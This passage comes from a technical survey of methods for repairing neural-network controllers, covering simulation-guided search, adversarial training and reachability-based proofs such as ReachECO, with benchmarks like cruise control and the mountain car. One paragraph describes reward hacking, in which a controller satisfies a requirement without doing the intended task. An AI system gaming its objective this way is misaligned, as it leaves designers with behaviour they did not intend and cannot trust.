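Here $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the command at step $t$, and $f$ is the model of the system. This also optimises whole runs, but it requires every solution to be safe, whereas AutoRepair trades the margin against the size of the change. In this version of the mountain car, the car had to be moving slowly when it reached the top. With the original network, it reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but was always moving too fast. The simple repair took 89.3 steps. Training on the new runs reduced this to 84.9, and the safety controller no longer had to intervene.

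A suitable formula can replace the planning. For the braking car, let

$$V = \frac{v^2}{10} - d,$$

which is the distance the car needs to stop minus the distance it has. If $V$ is zero or less after a command, full braking can still prevent a crash, so this one number is enough to judge the command. Formulas like this are hard to find for most systems.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a network to represent such a function alongside the controller. They write the conditions on a single step as a score $\varphi$, which is negative when the step breaks one of them. PGD, the attack used on image classifiers, searches for the states and disturbances with the lowest scores, and the training loss includes

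$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\bigl(0, -\varphi(x_i, w_i, d_i)\bigr)$$

for the $N$ worst cases found, where $x_i$ is the state, $w_i$ the effect of errors in the model and $d_i$ the disturbance. This is adversarial training of a controller with no labels. Like SpecRepair's penalty on the aircraft networks, it pushes the output only as far as the requirement demands.

They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. After training, a verifier could prove the requirement for a set of starting states 78 times as large as an older method of analysis could prove for the initial controller. Most of that gain came from the better verifier, which already proved 51 times as much before any training. Training the function alone enlarged the set by 32%, and training the function and the controller together enlarged it by 52%, so changing the controller helped only modestly.

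Some networks, such as TaxiNet, have exact labels, but Lyu and colleagues' argument applies to networks that output commands. An expert controller can often supply a good command for these networks too, though not the only good one. AutoRepair's test networks probably had such a source, since Lyu and colleagues trained them with algorithms that need example outputs to copy. Neither AutoRepair nor ContrRep was compared with using that source's commands for the failing runs, so it isn't clear that optimising the whole system worked better.

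An expert controller can fail on the states where a repair needs it. For the mountain car, Lu and colleagues asked a model-predictive controller to recover from 8,173 starting states on which the network had failed, and it succeeded from only 2. Recovery was possible from many more, since ISAR fixed 15.1% of the failing states by changing the network's weights. The expert had to plan 110 steps ahead, and its solver rarely found a plan that worked. Zhou and colleagues' method, trained on the 2 successful runs, repaired only 6.7% of the failing regions, and the proofs no longer held for about nine tenths of the proven regions.

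### What the score leaves out

Optimising the whole system makes the repair depend on the simulator. Oksanen checked this by driving the real tractor over a sloping field with eight controllers, including the two repaired by language models. All eight completed their parts of the course without intervention, but their typical sideways errors were 12.6 to 27.8 cm, compared with at most 9.4 cm in simulation. A simple hand-written controller had an error of 18.5 cm, and Fable's repair had 19.8 cm. The tractor drifted with the slope under every controller. The simulator did not include slopes, so further searching in it would not have exposed the problem. Oksanen did not drive the tractor with the unrepaired network, so the field test shows that the repaired ones work but not how much the repair improved real driving.

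Zhou and colleagues report that their method still worked in a driving simulator when the safety controller had only a rough model of the car. This is some evidence that the planning model doesn't have to be exact, although the test runs were simulated.

A search can also overfit the network to the tests that guide it. ContrRep reports success on the same 100 tests that guided its search, so its repairs may work less well on others. It changed only 10 to 14 weights, which limits how closely it could fit those tests, but only new tests could show whether it overfitted. AutoRepair tested its repaired networks on new runs, and they did about as well as on the runs used for retraining, with differences of at most 1.4 points. However, both sets of runs came from the same random process, so both could lack rare situations.

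The requirement itself may leave out something important. A car that never starts moving satisfies the cruise-control requirement as long as the car in front drives away, because the gap is large and its own speed is zero. Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards*, discuss this problem as reward hacking, in which a network earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. They recommend formal requirements as a remedy because these state the task more precisely than an improvised reward, although formal requirements still cover only what someone thought to write down.

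AutoRepair's preference for small changes gives some protection to behaviour outside the requirement. After one repair of the second cruise-control network, the car travelled almost as far as before and kept close to its intended speed, although the requirement covers neither. After the second fuel controller was repaired, more runs stayed within the permitted limit, but the fuel mixture was further from its target on average.

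A developer can add the missing condition, for example that the car must eventually reach a certain speed. But when conditions are joined by "and", the score is the smallest of their margins, so the new condition affects a run's score only when its margin is the smallest. On every other run, the car can become slower or less comfortable without changing the score.

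## Controller repairs proved safe for every starting state

Simulation can check a repaired controller from only finitely many starting states. To prove the controller safe from every starting state, a program has to follow whole sets of states at once, which is called reachability analysis. Programs that do this for neural-network controllers compete in an annual contest. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for the four that took part in 2026.

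### Following sets of states

The analysis works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Work out which commands the controller could give in that set.
3. Using the equations of the system, enclose every state it could reach by the time of the next command, and every state it could pass through on the way.
4. If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the proof has failed. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

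If a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, all later sets will stay inside it, so the proof holds for all time.

The exact sets can have complicated shapes, so programs usually enclose them in boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. In one cruise-control test, the state is the gap to the car in front and the speed at which the gap is closing, and the controller gives a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the gap is between 9.5 and 10.5 m and closing at 29 to 30 m/s, and the controller neither brakes nor accelerates, the gap one step later is between 6.5 and 7.6 m. The new box includes a gap of 6.5 m closing at 29 m/s, which no run can reach because it would have had to start at 9.4 m, outside the starting range.

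If the enclosure stays clear of the unsafe states, so does the real system, assuming the equations are right. The system may still be safe even if the enclosure touches an unsafe state.

After another step the gap is between 3.5 and 4.7 m. The cars haven't collided, but in some of these states a collision is already unavoidable. The strongest braking in this test is 100 m/s², about ten times what a real car can manage, and even with that braking a car closing at 30 m/s closes another $30^2/200 = 4.5$ m. The losing set is the set of states from which no sequence of commands can prevent a failure. In this test, it consists of the states with a closing speed $v$ and a gap of $v^2/200$ or less.

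A program that has the losing set can check a command by looking one step ahead, since the command only has to keep the system out of that set. The formula for the braking car in the previous section performed the same check. But for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can always compute the losing set exactly.

### What earlier repairs prove

Proving something about a network's individual outputs is easier than proving something about whole runs. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) applies the set calculation to the network alone. For a ReLU network the calculation can be exact, so their program finds every output that breaks the requirement and every input that produces such an output. It then retrains the network to move the corners of the regions of bad outputs to the nearest allowed outputs, and repeats this until no bad outputs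 remain.

The method repaired all 35 faulty ACAS Xu networks. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on an average of 99.7% of random test inputs. Most repairs took about a minute, but two networks with large input regions took one hour and two hours.

The program also succeeded in all 15 attempts to repair three networks that land a simulated rocket. Each network had to make the thrusters push back when the rocket is tilting and still turning the same way. The repaired networks provably do this, but the proof doesn't cover whether the rocket lands upright.

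Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, use a one-step requirement that does imply safe runs. Their robot has to drive around an obstacle. Let $h$ be its squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's squared radius. They require

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the network's command and $\gamma$ is a constant. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly $h$ may shrink, so it never falls below zero.

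A solver then changes the weights of one layer to satisfy this inequality while keeping the error on the training data small. It needs a yes/no variable for whether each neuron from that layer onwards is on for each example, so the problem is a mixed-integer one and is hard to solve for systems with many inputs. The solver enforces the inequality only at sampled states, so the guarantee doesn't cover the states between them. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) applies this kind of repair to a powered ankle prosthesis. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) extends it to several layers and adds limits on the system's predicted behaviour.

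*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) repairs one bad state at a time in a lattice network. Such a network takes the smallest value in each of several groups of linear functions and outputs the largest of those values. One linear function therefore determines the command around any state, and the network stores its coefficients separately from the others. The method changes that function so that the next state is safe, then adjusts the others so that the repaired function still determines the command there. Both steps are convex optimisation problems, which solvers handle quickly, and the paper's example took about eight seconds.

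The repair makes one state safe for one step. It also comes with a proof that starting states that were safe before the repair remain safe, based on a limit on how far any run from them can travel. In the simulated car example, the proof covers seven steps of 0.01 seconds each. The car moves about 2 cm in that time and the unsafe region is more than 3 m away, so the guarantee adds little in this case.

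In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use the term "repair with preservation" for the problem of fixing as many failing starting states as possible without breaking any that succeed. Their method, ISAR, is the random search over weights described in the previous section.

ISAR uses proofs about whole runs only before and after the search, because a proof for one region of the mountain car took over half an hour on average. During the search, it uses 100 sampled starts per region. Its score includes the logarithm of the protected runs' margins, which drops steeply as a margin approaches zero and so discourages changes that bring a protected run close to failure. The final proofs are not guaranteed to succeed, although they did for both the underwater vehicle and the mountain car.

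The regions that ISAR repaired have a weaker guarantee, because a region counted as repaired if none of its 100 sampled starting states failed. By that standard, ISAR repaired 730 regions for the underwater vehicle, but the number proved safe rose only from 141 to 173 out of 2,000. For the mountain car, it repaired 123 regions, and the number proved safe rose from 366 to 469 out of 900.

### Searching back for an earlier correction

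In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues use the failed proof to decide what to change. Their program, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and give one fixed command in each cell. The controllers in their tests are logic circuits made of small look-up tables, which gradient descent can train much as it trains a network. ReachECO splits any box that crosses a cell boundary and moves each piece forward under its cell's command, so it doesn't have to approximate the controller's output.

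A repair has five steps:

1. Follow the boxes forward until one fails, meaning that its command could lead to an unsafe state or to a state known to be in the losing set.
2. Search for a different command for that box.
3. If none works, go back to the box it came from and search for commands that keep the system safe for two steps. If that fails too, go back again and look for three safe steps, and so on.
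4. Choose one command for each affected cell so that all the corrections found so far hold together.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The two-step search from a box $B_0$ looks for commands $a_0$ and $a_1$ such that

$$\exists a_0:\ \mathrm{safe}(B_0,a_0)\ \wedge\ \forall B_1 \in \mathrm{Succ}(B_0,a_0)\ \ \exists a_1:\ \mathrm{safe}(B_1,a_1).$$

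$\mathrm{Succ}(B_0,a_0)$ is the set of boxes that $B_0$ can lead to under command $a_0$, and each of them needs a safe command of its own.

In the cruise-control example, suppose the program is given only the requirement that the gap must not fall below zero. If the controller keeps doing nothing, the lower limit of the gap falls from 9.5 m to 6.5, 3.5 and 0.5 m, and a collision follows at the next step. Even full braking can't prevent the collision from 0.5 m, and from 3.5 m it only delays the collision to the second step. From 6.5 m, full braking stops the gap from closing with 2 m to spare, so the controller should be corrected there. If the program had been given the losing set, it would have stopped at 6.5 m and looked only one step ahead. Braking at 40 m/s² for that step is enough to keep every state in the box out of the losing set.

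ReachECO can also learn parts of the losing set as it runs. If every available command takes a box entirely into states known to be lost, the box is lost too, and the program adds it to the set. In the cruise-control test with gaps of up to 30 m, this reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 29. Giving the program the exact losing set reduced the average to 3 seconds.

### Corrections that conflict

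Suppose one failing path through a cell is safe only if the vehicle steers left there, and another only if it steers right. Retraining on both labels would push the network towards their average, which could be unsafe for both paths. ReachECO instead gives all the corrections to a constraint solver, which picks exactly one command per cell, favouring commands close to the originals. If no choice satisfies every correction, the program goes back a step on a conflicting path to correct it before it reaches that cell.

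The program can't go back past the starting states, so it returns "unknown" if it finds no safe commands there or if the corrections that apply from the start contradict one another.

The finished repair is a patch on the original controller $\pi_0$:

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q .$$

The sum runs over the changed cells. $g_q(x)$ is 1 if the state $x$ lies in cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the change in that cell's command. The command does not change outside these cells. But a run that passes through a changed cell will take a different course afterwards, so the program has to repeat the forward analysis from there. When the losing set was given, the cruise-control patches added an average of about 129 look-up tables to circuits of about 1,270.

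### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. One is soundness: if the program returns a controller, no run from any of the given starting states enters an unsafe state within the stated number of steps. If the sets have stopped growing, this holds for all time. In a task with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal. The theorem assumes that the boxes contain every state the system can reach.

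By the termination theorem, the program always stops if the numbers of cells, commands and time steps are finite and the solver finds a joint choice of commands whenever one exists. It returns either a certified controller (one it has proved safe) or "unknown". It stops because each new correction rules out the current controller, and the grid allows only finitely many controllers. The program may drop some older corrections to resolve a conflict, but it never drops one that applies from the start, so it can't loop forever.

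The corresponding question for retraining ordinary networks is still open. A finite bound can still be enormous, though, like the one derived earlier for retraining with a safety margin. The cruise-control grid has 6,724 cells with up to 12 possible commands each, so the number of controllers has more than 7,000 digits. The repairs took seconds in experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that speed.

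The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified controller if its search tries every command and a suitable controller exists on the same grid. That controller must be safe for the required number of steps according to ReachECO's own box calculation, and it must avoid the losing set ReachECO has built up by the end. Trying every command is usually too slow, and Kresse and colleagues call it largely aspirational. A more practical version of the theorem requires only that the search include the commands this safe controller would use. Neither version covers a controller that is safe in reality but whose boxes touch an unsafe state.

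### Comparison with retraining

For the cruise-control test, Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers by reinforcement learning. The controllers collided with the car in front in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. The proof had to cover about 96% of the states in which the gap is under 100 m and closing but braking can still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them free of collisions for all time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

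Kresse and colleagues compared it with retraining that also used a verifier. After each failed proof, the program labelled the failing states with full braking and mixed them with states from 100,000 safe transitions, labelled with the original commands. It then retrained the controller and tried the proof again, repeating these steps until the proof succeeded. They retrained the same grid controllers and ordinary ReLU networks this way, and also tried the patching method REASSURE on one ReLU network.

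| Method | Known in advance | Certified | Time | States with a changed command | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Losing set | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining, grid controllers | Losing set | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining, ReLU networks | Losing set | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Losing set | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
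| ReachECO, full braking only | Unsafe states | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym, ReLU networks | Unsafe states | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Commands range from $-1$ for full acceleration to 1 for full braking. A command counts as changed if it differs from the original by more than a millionth, and the last column gives the average size of the difference over all the states compared. For the ReLU networks, these figures come from 100,000 random states. The times include the proof, except those for REASSURE and STLGym.

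On the grid controllers, retraining changed almost every command, and its average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's. Retraining labelled every failing state with full braking, even when gentler braking would have been enough. That could explain some of this, but it can't be the main reason, because ReachECO changed only 12.6% of commands when full braking was the only correction it could use.

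Retraining appears to have worked better on the ReLU networks than on the grid controllers. It changed nearly half of the networks' commands, but the average change was the same as ReachECO's, so many of the changes must have been tiny. The one ReLU network with a reported collision rate collided in 12.7% of runs, less often than four of the five grid controllers. The comparison isn't exact, because the two kinds of controller started with different faults.

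REASSURE made the smallest changes, but the verifier couldn't check a network with this kind of patch, so nobody knows whether the repair is safe. The network it repaired also had fewer failures to correct than most of the grid controllers.

With the losing set excluded, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with STLGym, which uses the margin as a reward. They ran STLGym five times for 200,000 further training steps and tested the network at ten points in each run. It collided at every point when it started close to the losing set, so they didn't attempt a proof. ReachECO certified all five of its controllers, but it was told to try only full braking, which requires already knowing how to avoid a collision. With a general set of 11 commands, it needed to search at least 11 steps ahead for gaps of up to 100 m, which was infeasible.

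### Passing 1,000 runs and failing the proof

In another test, Car2D, a controller steers a simulated car past two obstacles, starting anywhere in a one-square-metre area. The controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found that the car might enter an unsafe state within three steps, so the proof failed. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded. The repair took 42 seconds. Most corrections needed a search only one step ahead, and seven needed a search three steps ahead.

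The simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Those cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, since a controller that fails in 0.3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. The original controller may also have been perfectly safe, with only the boxes touching the obstacle. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, and in the second case the repair changed correct behaviour only to make the proof work.

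The same thing happened with a spacecraft that must slow down as it approaches a docking point. One controller was safe in every simulated run but needed changes to five cells before the proof succeeded. Another needed no changes, even though it sometimes failed from starting positions outside the region the proof covered. A third failed in 24% of simulated runs from inside that region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 of about 690 million cells. The three proofs took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. In the 2025 contest, no tool proved safety for all of a smaller starting region, although the controller there was an ordinary network.

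### Where the proofs stop

All these systems have two or four state variables. In the docking grid, each variable has 162 intervals, so one more variable would multiply the number of cells by 162. The method can't divide camera pictures like TaxiNet's into cells, because a picture contains thousands of numbers. Even if it could, the proof would need equations for how the picture changes as the aircraft moves.

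The repair method also requires a grid controller, so a developer with an ordinary network would first have to train one to replace it, which is a much bigger change than a repair. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work in which their circuits did about as well as ordinary networks on hard control tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid walk, but they didn't try to repair controllers for tasks of that size.

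The boxes can be too loose in larger problems. Kresse and colleagues describe their calculation as relatively coarse, and they had to design it separately for each test. Tighter boxes would lead to fewer unnecessary changes and "unknown" answers, but might take longer to compute.

Like searches in a simulator, the proofs depend on the model of the system. A proof based on the simulated tractor's equations, for instance, would not have covered the drift on slopes. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it doesn't apply if that car brakes.
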